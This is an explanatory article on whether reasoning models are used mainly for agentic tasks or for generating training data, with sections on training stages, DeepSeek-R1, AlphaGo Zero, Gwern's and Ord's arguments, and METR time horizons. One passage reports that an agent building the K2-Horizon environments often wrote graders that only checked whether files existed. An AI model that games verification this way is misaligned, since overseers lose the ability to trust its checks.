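# What Reasoning Models Are Mainly For: Doing Tasks as Agents or Making Training Data for the Next Model

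## Reasoning models and the two uses of what they produce

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it use more computing power to produce a better answer. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. All of a reasoning model's output is text, whether reasoning, computer code, commands for other programs, or replies. A company can sell that text as finished work, for instance when an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools) repairs a customer's software. It can also keep the text and train a better model on it. Industry observers disagree about which use matters more, and the writer Gwern Branwen has argued that the training data does.

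### From raw text to a working model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. To generate text, a program uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Engineers call this inference, and the other operation, which changes the weights, is training.

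Training runs in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents these stages unusually fully. In pre-training, the team's largest model, with about 375 billion weights, was trained to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Pre-training uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, in this case about 1.9 trillion tokens, with longer documents and records of agents at work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes mid-training as preparation that instils habits such as checking a result or backtracking, which later training can then strengthen.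 The book cites an experiment in which the same training recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen models but did not improve that of Meta's Llama models, which had not had that preparation.

Post-training turns the result into something people can use. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example responses. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer then deploys the model on its servers, and customers send it work. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that developers increasingly use post-training to improve their models.

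### What o1 added

Researchers had known since 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out their steps, which are called a chain of thought. For 17 × 24, the chain might be "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, together 408". OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to use its chain of thought well. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), training made o1 better at correcting its own mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones and dropping an approach that was not working.

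The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-problem mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. The first plots accuracy against the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and the second plots it against the computing power the finished model used while answering. Accuracy climbs steadily in both, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computing power by the same factor.

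Scores on the 2024 contest illustrate the second chart. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when its answer was the most common one among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked the answer from 1,000 attempts. The gains above 74% came from more inference and better selection among the attempts.

OpenAI put no absolute amounts on the charts, so outsiders cannot use them to compare the benefit of a dollar spent on training with that of a dollar spent on answering. From a later chart comparing o1 with its successor o3, the research group Epoch AI concluded that the training axis most likely covers only reinforcement learning, not pre-training, and that o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1.

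The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls DeepSeek's account of R1 the clearest documentation of how to make a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first experiment, R1-Zero, that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The model made 16 attempts at each question, each initially limited to 32,768 tokens. Each attempt, from the first word of reasoning to the answer, is called a rollout. A verifier then scored each rollout. For mathematics problems, the verifier was a program that compared the final answer with the answer key, and for programming problems it was a set of test cases.

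The training program compares each rollout only with its siblings. If rollout *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less so. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. Over the run, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, even though length earned no reward.

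Unlike R1, an agent can use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, because a program runs the model in a loop. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the loop that all such agents share. The program takes a user's input and has the model generate either a reply or a "tool call", a request to run some other program. If the model writes a command to run a test suite, the surrounding program runs it, appends the output to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final reply. A rollout by an agent therefore contains the tools' output as well as the model's own words.

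### One transcript, two destinations

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an agent has to fix a program that shows the wrong date to users in some time zones. The agent reads the code and rewrites the function that formats dates, but the tests still fail. It upgrades a library, which breaks two more tests, and undoes the upgrade. It runs a command with a missing argument, gets an error message and runs it again correctly. Finally, it traces the fault to the place where the program saves a record without its time zone, changes two lines there, and every test passes. The transcript can easily reach 30,000 tokens, about the average for the coding transcripts in *K2-Horizon*.

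A customer who asked for the repair gets two changed lines and a short explanation. The dead ends only made the repair slower and more expensive, and the customer may never see them. With o1, OpenAI showed users a summary of the chain of thought and withheld the original, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

If the developer keeps the transcript for training, it first checks whether the repair works by running tests that the agent never saw. When DeepSeek collected examples for R1, it sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long, unreadable paragraphs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other kinds.

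Cleaning an agent's transcript takes more work. The filter in *K2-Horizon* checks every tool call against the declared list of tools. It rejects transcripts in which the agent keeps repeating itself without making progress, and those in which the model calls itself Claude or ChatGPT. (One transcript that had slipped through contained the same idle action 819 times, with new reasoning each time, while the terminal hung.) For some sources, the filter allows failed commands if the agent did not simply repeat the failing call, made no more than three errors in a row and ended with a command that worked. The time-zone repair would pass under these rules despite its missing argument.

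Training data now includes agents' failed attempts. A public code repository records the finished change but seldom the wrong guesses before it. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) added more than a million agent transcripts to the mid-training of NVIDIA's Nemotron models to teach what such records lack, including testing a change and recovering from a failure. They trained the model to predict only the agent's own turns. The terminal's output stayed in context, but they excluded it from the training objective because training on it as well made the final model worse.

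The K2 team only occasionally filtered its training transcripts for correctness, because it believed that even a failed attempt demonstrates exploring and planning. It replayed the correct transcripts in the final phase of training.

Synthetic data is training text written by a model, so the time-zone transcript becomes synthetic data once it enters a training set. Training one model to reproduce the output of another, called the teacher, is distillation. DeepSeek, for example, trained several small models on R1's output, and they reasoned far better afterwards. The teacher can also be the same model given more time to work, and this case is important in what follows.

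### Inference at deployment and inference during training

Writing the transcript took the same inference on either path, but it served a different party's purpose. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, draws this distinction between additional inference that a developer spends at deployment and during training. Inference at deployment goes into users' tasks and has to be repeated for every new question. During training, it is part of the developer's own process and improves the model's weights, so later users get a better model without the extra inference being repeated. Ord considers each case separately to work out its consequences, but expects developers to do both.

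One form of inference during training produces synthetic data. A reasoning model writes many proofs or programs, and developers use the good ones to pre-train a new model. The other form alternates two steps, amplification and distillation, which Ord explains with AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017. Given a position, its neural network suggested likely moves and estimated who would win. Amplification uses more inference to get better output. In AlphaGo Zero, a search procedure called the network thousands of times to look ahead, and so found better moves than the network suggested on its own. In the distillation step, DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's results directly. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

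After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network alone, without search, reached 3,055. Much of the ability that had once required search was now in the network's weights. Ord left open whether language models can improve in the same way.

### Problems, solutions and judgments

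"Data that a model made itself" can mean several things, because the model may have supplied the problem, the solution, the judgment of the solution, or more than one of these. In R1's mathematics training, people wrote the problems and the answer keys, and the model supplied only the solutions.

Grading was less simple for programming problems, because the contest websites from which DeepSeek took them keep their test cases private. The company had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate new test cases. It discarded tests that failed solutions known to be correct, then chose those that exposed errors in solutions known to be wrong. A model therefore supplied part of the judgment, but its tests were checked against people's past work. For other questions that no simple rule could grade, *DeepSeek-R1* describes using DeepSeek-V3 to judge responses against a reference answer.

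In *K2-Horizon*, models helped create the coding problems too. The team started from a change that a public project's maintainers had accepted. A model wrote a description of the task, and an agent built the environment and the grading script. The team accepted the result only if the script failed on the old code and passed with the original human fix. Even so, the agent often wrote graders that ran no real tests, such as ones that only checked whether certain files existed, so the team had to add another model to inspect them. About 64,000 environments passed validation, and 38,000 of those were good enough for reinforcement learning. For a separate set of 2.3 million transcripts, models wrote both the tasks and the solutions, and nobody judged the solutions. Instead, the team adjusted the hints in each task so that most tasks would be neither hopeless nor trivial.

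The human fix still ties those 38,000 tasks to something outside the models. When the model supplies both the attempts and the judgments, with no such tie, the process is closed-loop self-improvement.

### Three meanings of "main use"

The main use of reasoning models could be the one that takes the most computing power, brings in the most revenue, or contributes most to progress in AI. The same use may not rank first on all three measures.

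For computing power, Ord's essay for Forethought gives a rough formula, without constant factors:

*C* ≈ *ND* + *C*(post-training) + *dNI*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens in pre-training, *d* the number of questions that users ask and *I* the number of tokens per answer. With Ord's round figures for a model of the GPT-4 class (*N* = 10¹², *D* = 10¹³, *I* = 1,000), the total compute used to serve users exceeds that used for pre-training after ten billion questions. The middle term includes inference during training, which outsiders can rarely distinguish from the rest of that term.

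Revenue is easier to assign. A customer pays for the repaired program, while a transcript in a training set brings in no revenue until customers pay to use the model trained on it.

Contribution to progress is the hardest to measure because it requires a comparison with a model trained without the data. In a small-scale comparison, Singhal and colleagues mid-trained one copy of a model on a mixture that was about a tenth agent transcripts and another copy on a mixture without them, then fine-tuned both identically. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, the first copy solved 63.5% and the second 60.5%. A copy with no mid-training solved 59.7%, so most of the gain came from the transcripts.

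Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did impressively well on benchmarks, although Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning used less than 0.01% as much computing power as its pre-training. Before the reinforcement learning, Microsoft had trained it on reasoning generated by o3-mini, which OpenAI was selling to customers at the time.

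## The case that their main product is training data

In an online discussion of o1 in January 2025, Gwern argued that much of the point of such a model is "not to deploy it, but to generate training data for the next model" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The claim is mainly about contribution to progress and secondarily about computing power, and it does not concern revenue.

### From solved problems to a better model

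The argument begins with the claim that the transcript of every problem o1 solves can become a training example for o3. If o1 made several failed attempts before reaching the answer, OpenAI could cut them and train o3 on only the steps that led to the answer, so that o3 would solve similar problems faster.

One participant in the discussion doubted that this editing would work, because models seem to learn poorly from rearranged chains of thought. DeepSeek discarded messy transcripts when it built R1, but the K2 team later kept many failed attempts on purpose. Gwern's argument doesn't depend on the editing, only on solved problems making the next model better.

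o1's transcripts should be unusually good training data because o1 produces them with search. Gwern uses "search" for any method that uses inference compute to try out possibilities, such as a longer chain of thought or looking ahead in a game. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had often pointed out that even a fairly short search can make a network perform as well as one that is hundreds or thousands of times larger. A transcript made with search therefore resembles the work of a much larger model, and a developer can train on it before anyone has built that model.

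However, more search on the same model soon stops being worthwhile. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examined every line of play would need roughly 35 times as much computing power to look one move further ahead. Gwern remarked that if examining more positions than a grandmaster were enough, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s, since that is easy to do. Choosing better which moves to examine helps far more, and that ability comes from the network's weights. The developer therefore needs a smarter model to search better, and the search has already produced the data for training one.

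In December 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it would be strange to be able to buy marginally more performance for exponentially more money. Gwern replied that few customers want that bargain for a single answer, but a developer might, because an improvement to the weights benefits every later answer. If a model costs 1,000 times the usual amount to run, the company can keep it in-house, train on its output, and soon have a better model that costs 100 times the usual amount, then 10 times, then no more than usual. Gwern concluded that outsiders might never see some of the models in between. They would still see data centres running for several months until a smarter model comes out, but nearly all the work might be rollouts, since training on them takes little compute by comparison.

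This last step holds only if serving customers takes chips away from training. Sales also pay for chips, and if they pay for more than are needed to serve customers, selling a model speeds up work on its successor.

### Training against search in Hex

Gwern based the claim that the gains from search flatten out on Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, which trained many programs to play Hex with AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general version of AlphaGo Zero. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect one pair of opposite sides of the board. The board can be any size, so experiments that need little compute can be run on small boards to predict the results on larger ones.

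Playing strength rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, at the same rate on every board size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in the games Connect Four and Pentago, so this part of the result is not unique to Hex.

Jones also varied how much each trained program searched before it moved. As search increased, a program's strength rose along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off. Programs with more training levelled off at a higher strength. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. Jones's explanation for this trade-off is that search during play has to deal only with the position on the board, while training has to improve the network's play in all positions.

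The exchange rate determines when following Gwern's advice would save compute overall. Let *T* be the compute for training a program and *S* the compute for all the searching it will do in its lifetime. Ten times as much training adds 9*T* and saves fourteen-fifteenths of *S*, so there is a net saving once *S* is more than about 9.6*T*. Cutting the search a thousandfold, as in Gwern's example, would take about 350 times as much training. That much training is worthwhile if millions of people use the program, but it uses far more compute than it saves if the program answers only a few hard questions.

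Training in Jones's experiment already includes a lot of search, because AlphaZero learns from practice games in which it searches before every move. So the trade-off is largely between searching in those games and searching in a game that counts.

In an essay for Forethought, Ord estimates that ten times as much inference often helps a language model as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. He bases this partly on Jones, whose figures for the board game Hex work out at about 7 times. Ord also observes that many ways of adding inference reach a plateau, after which more inference doesn't help. OpenAI's o3 looked like an exception because it used up to 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and its scores were still rising. But the chart behind that comparison includes several models, and the largest jump came with the change from o1 to o3,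 much as Gwern would predict. The versions of o1 scored between 25% and 32%, and those of o3 between 76% and 88%.

### The study that Gwern set aside

An experiment with actual language models seemed to point the other way. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model with about 14 times as many weights. The small model could revise its answers repeatedly or use a learned scoring function to search among many attempts, while the large one answered once. The team tested both models on 500 competition mathematics problems, sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

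To make the comparison fair, the team gave both models the same total compute for pre-training and answering. A larger model costs more to train and to run, and the small model could spend the difference on extra inference. If the large model has *M* times as many weights, and *R* is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number in pre-training, the small model's inference grows by a factor of

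*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*.

With *M* = 14, the small model gets about 258 times its normal inference compute when *R* = 0.16, but only about 16 times when *R* = 22, because the pre-training compute it saves is small relative to the inference compute of a heavily used model. On easy and medium problems, extra inference generally beat the larger model when *R* was low. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped little, and the larger model usually did better.

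Gwern gave two reasons for preferring Jones. The first was that Snell and colleagues kept their models frozen. This is a fair objection to using their results here, because they did not train a new model on the solutions and so could not measure the solutions' value as training data. The second was that they looked at average performance, when the valuable problems are the hardest ones, which existing models cannot solve. This objection seems unfair, because the study reported its results by difficulty, and its results on the hardest problems support Gwern's view that more search is no substitute for a better model.

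The study also supports Gwern's case because search did best when *R* was low. Snell and colleagues pointed out that *R* is usually low when a developer uses search to improve a model, since the developer generates far fewer tokens than it used in pre-training. They suggested distilling the results of search back into the model as the next step. But search found few solutions to the hardest problems, so it would supply little training data on them. A developer would have to train on solutions to problems of medium difficulty and hope that each new model could solve some harder ones.

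### AlphaGo Zero, step by step

In Go, a network did advance in this way, from random moves to superhuman play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the cycle:

1. The network starts with random weights. Given a position, it outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each one follows a line of play into the future, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that earlier simulations have neglected. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
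3. The program converts the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π, and picks its move from them.
4. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1.
5. Training adjusts the weights to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*.
6. The updated network guides the search in the next games.

Step 5 minimises the quantity

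*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + a small penalty on large weights,

where the sum runs over all moves. The first term shrinks as the network predicts winners better, and the second as it gives higher probability to the moves that the search preferred. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it works well and spends half of its simulations on it. Training then pushes the 10% towards 50%. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with that move near the top of the list and can spend its simulations on what happens afterwards. The search improves along with the network, which, as Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, put it, "chases this moving target".

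After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting human professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. In Go, then, data from self-play was better than human data.

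The published figures also allow a rough check of Gwern's guess about computing power. In the first three days, the program played 4.9 million games. At about 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, the network made about 1.6 trillion evaluations. Training processed 1.4 billion positions. Even if training on a position takes three times as much compute as evaluating it, self-play took over 350 times as much compute as training.

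The ratio would be much lower for a reasoning model. AlphaGo Zero needed 1,600 evaluations to produce one training example, whereas every token in a rollout can serve as a training token. Training on a token also takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so generating rollouts would take more arithmetic than training only if the developer discarded most of them.

A second, larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament, with these results:

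| Player | Elo rating | How it chose moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Search, on 4 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Search, on 4 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Search, on 48 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Search, on 176 graphics chips |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | The network's first choice, with no search |

On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. The network alone came within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 running on 176 chips. Gwern predicts a final model of this kind, one that is strong but takes little compute to run.

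Yet after 29 million practice games, the same network was still 2,130 points stronger when it used search during play, which taken literally means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search. Without search, it would also have lost nearly every game to AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero is therefore strong evidence that search makes good training data, but it does little to show that a developer who trains on that data can leave search out of the product.

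### The same cycle with language models

Ord's version for language models would start from GPT-4o. Amplification lets the model reason at length before it answers, as o1 does. Distillation then trains a new model to give the final answer without the hidden reasoning. The new model should be more capable than GPT-4o with the same compute per answer, and it becomes the starting point for the next round. A round might be much shorter than the time between major pre-training runs.

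Ord thinks it is far from clear that this would work, and lists several ways it could stall. The gains might level off early. Each new model might need many more weights than the last to learn what the amplified model can do. Each round might take too long, or the process might need too many rounds. The engineering problems might take years to solve.

The first two correspond to limits that Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) had already identified in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They discovered the same cycle independently of DeepMind and called it expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. The expert's lead limits how much the apprentice can gain in a round, and the actual gain depends on how closely the apprentice can imitate the expert. If longer reasoning stopped producing better answers, a language model would have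 no better expert to learn from. If the answers kept improving but the model could not learn to give them without the reasoning, it could not imitate the expert. AlphaGo Zero stopped improving for the second reason, because its network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search, even though the search was still far ahead.

Gwern noted that a developer doesn't have to keep the same apprentice. In each round, the developer can train a new network from scratch, larger or of a different design, on the best data so far. The developer would then avoid being limited by a network that is too small, but would need another expensive training run.

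Published practice also differs from Ord's sketch in what the new model learns. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output learned to write out their reasoning as R1 does, not to skip it. They became better at searching for an answer, but they still need a lot of compute for inference when deployed.

Go also has the advantage that every finished game has a winner, however badly both sides played. For the many tasks with no such result, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which people break a task into smaller pieces, the current model solves the pieces, and the combined solution becomes training data for the whole task. OpenAI said at the time that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one up. R1 is closer to expert iteration and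 to AlphaGo Zero because it learned mathematics from an answer key.

### Gwern's own doubts

Gwern was trying to explain why people at OpenAI had become so optimistic, but did not fully share their optimism. In the comment, Gwern warned that o1-style training might be a trick that raises benchmark scores once and shocks everyone before progress returns to its normal pace. Later in the discussion, Gwern was sceptical about how widely the approach would generalise.

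One reason was that skill at programming does not necessarily transfer to tasks such as booking plane tickets, and o1 had done worse than its predecessor on some benchmarks. The other was that few fields have a reliable way to judge results. AlphaZero cannot cheat the rules of Go, but most tasks have no comparable check, and participants disagreed about where the feedback would come from. Gwern pointed out that even in mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is interesting.

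Gwern also gave reasons these doubts might be mistaken. Models trained on a narrow range of tasks sometimes begin to generalise quite suddenly once the range is wide enough. Gwern also wondered whether OpenAI thought that becoming very good at mathematics and programming would be enough, because it could then hand the remaining problems to the AI.

The plane-ticket objection has weakened since. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 (recorded in The Sun's *LIVE*, 2025), OpenAI reported that the model scored 97% on a test of using software tools and working with a customer to restore phone service. Two months earlier, no model had scored above 49%. This is office work much like booking a flight. However, OpenAI did not say whether it had trained GPT-5 on similar tasks, so transfer may explain little of the improvement.

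### What developers have said since

At the same launch, an OpenAI researcher confirmed part of Gwern's account. The researcher said the company had used o3 to write a "high-quality synthetic curriculum" meant to teach GPT-5 complex topics better than raw web text could. The researcher added that this foreshadowed recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models does more to create the training data for the next.

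Gwern had in mind the record of a model solving problems, while a curriculum suggests explanations and exercises written to teach. OpenAI gave no figure for how much of this text it used or how much the text improved GPT-5. OpenAI had not held o3 back to produce this text, since its system card for GPT-5 (the technical document that accompanies a new model) refers to o3 as a live model.

European law has since led to more detailed disclosure. The template that developers must fill in under the EU's AI Act has a section on synthetic data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of such data. It adds that specialised models from OpenAI and other companies may have written examples of reasoning and coding, among other things. OpenAI also states that GPT-6 Astra is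 not a modified version of an earlier model. Whatever it got from its predecessors therefore came through training data rather than their weights, as in Gwern's remark about training a new network from scratch.

Anthropic discloses less. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model from June 2026, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material, alongside web pages and other datasets, but does not name those other models in that passage. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the training data and methods among the details Anthropic had not disclosed.

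Gwern was therefore right that developers would train new models on the output of old ones, and OpenAI has done so for more than one generation. It is harder to tell whether this is the older models' main use. GPT-6 Astra's training text was more than 10 trillion tokens, and OpenAI does not say what share of it was synthetic. OpenAI named GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in answer to a question about models "available on the market", so customers could also use all three.

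## The case that their main use is carrying out tasks as agents

In July 2024, two months before it released o1, OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale for tracking its progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, which can converse; reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do; agents, which can take actions; innovators, which can help with invention; and organizations, which can do the work of an organization. OpenAI's executives placed the company on the first level and close to the second. Quartz described the third level, agents, as AI that can act for "several days" on a user's behalf.

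OpenAI therefore expected agents to follow reasoners. But the scale ranks abilities rather than uses, and the level after agents is closer to what Gwern had in mind. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, the original report, described the scale as an attempt to explain the company's thinking about safety and the future of AI.

The argument for agents as the main use is that reasoning makes a model reliable enough to finish long tasks, and that customers pay for finished tasks. The argument is first about revenue, but also about computing power, since every new task needs new inference.

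### Why small errors matter over many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that "marginal gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential improvements" in the length of task a model can complete. They add that employers usually pay people for their time, so an agent's economic value may depend more on the length of task it can complete than on its score on short questions.

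Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent of each other, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing *t* steps is then *p*ᵗ. The longest task the agent can complete with probability *s* has

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. For three levels of reliability, this gives:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
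|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99.9% adds only about two points on a benchmark of one-step questions, but it turns an agent that usually fails at a 100-step task into one that usually succeeds.

Reasoning can produce this improvement even if the agent gets no better at doing a step right the first time. Suppose it still makes mistakes on 2% of steps but notices and fixes 19 out of 20 of them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, which gives the 99.9% success rate per step in the table. The agent in the time-zone example recovered this way when it undid the library upgrade and reran the faulty command. Planning also helps by shortening the task. If the agent had traced the fault before changing anything and needed only 40 steps, it would have succeeded 45% of the time even with a 98%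 success rate per step.

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a long task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested had fallen below 50% accuracy by the fifteenth turn.

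Part of the reason was that earlier errors made later ones more likely. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did, and larger models were no less susceptible. The Qwen models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. Another possibility is that the models reasoned afresh at each turn because they could no longer see their earlier reasoning.

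They also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reach that accuracy on even four. R1, its reasoning counterpart, could do more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Majority voting across several attempts helped only slightly, so extra computation was far more useful in one long chain of reasoning than in many short ones.

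This is good evidence that reasoning prevents slips, though an agent could do this task with a calculator. The researchers supplied both the plan and the facts, and they accept that doing well here is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### Where the gains from reinforcement learning appear

Ord, whose essay for Forethought discussed both uses of inference, later analysed how much of a reasoning model's improvement depends on letting it write at length. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) compares Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumed was the model Anthropic had trained further to make Sonnet 3.7.

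Epoch AI had run Sonnet 3.7 with different amounts of reasoning, and the model's scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. Ord used this trend to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score if it wrote no more than the older model. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the gain from training when both models write the same amount. The rest of the improvement came from writing more, up to 30 times as much on MATH level 5.

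| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the improvement to each source. They measured the effect of training by switching off Sonnet 3.7's hidden reasoning, but the model still wrote about twice as much as the older one. Ord's method corrects for that difference.

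The result rests on one pair of models and a guess about how they are related. Ord notes that if Anthropic had started from something better than Sonnet 3.5, longer reasoning would account for even more of the gain. His explanation is that reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of long chains of thought, so training's small share of the gain doesn't mean it mattered little. The table mainly shows that the developer pays for most of the gain at deployment, since a chain of thought 30 times as long costs 30 times as much for every question.

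Ord extended the argument in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's published charts. In them, a 100-fold increase in computing power for inference typically raised scores as much as a 10,000-fold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning. Increases that large in reinforcement learning were practical at first because developers started from very little. Ord expected them to become impractical soon, after which most further gains from this kind of training would require longer reasoning, which makes deployment more expensive.

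This supports the agent view in one respect, because a customer who wants the model's best work has to pay for the long chain of thought. But if the developer can distil those chains into its next model, the repeated cost becomes a training expense. Ord's comparison covers only one generation of reasoning models, so it cannot show how often that happens.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, raised a different objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, arguing that models use more tokens partly because people give them bigger jobs. A person also charges more for ten hours' work than for one. If an agent costs $2 to run on a job that a person would do for $100, and its successor costs $20 on a $1,000 job, inference spending has grown tenfold but is still 2% of the human cost. Developers can keep increasing spending this way indefinitely, but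 the percentage has to stop growing once the agent costs as much as a person.

Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts used invented data to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence for it. One reader suggested testing the idea by checking whether the cost of inference is doubling faster than task length.

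### How long the tasks have become

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides the best-known estimates of task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the "50% time horizon". METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

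A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. They attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, the mechanism the agent view relies on. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with one of the researchers. In January METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. That was already too few by May, when METR added an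 early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

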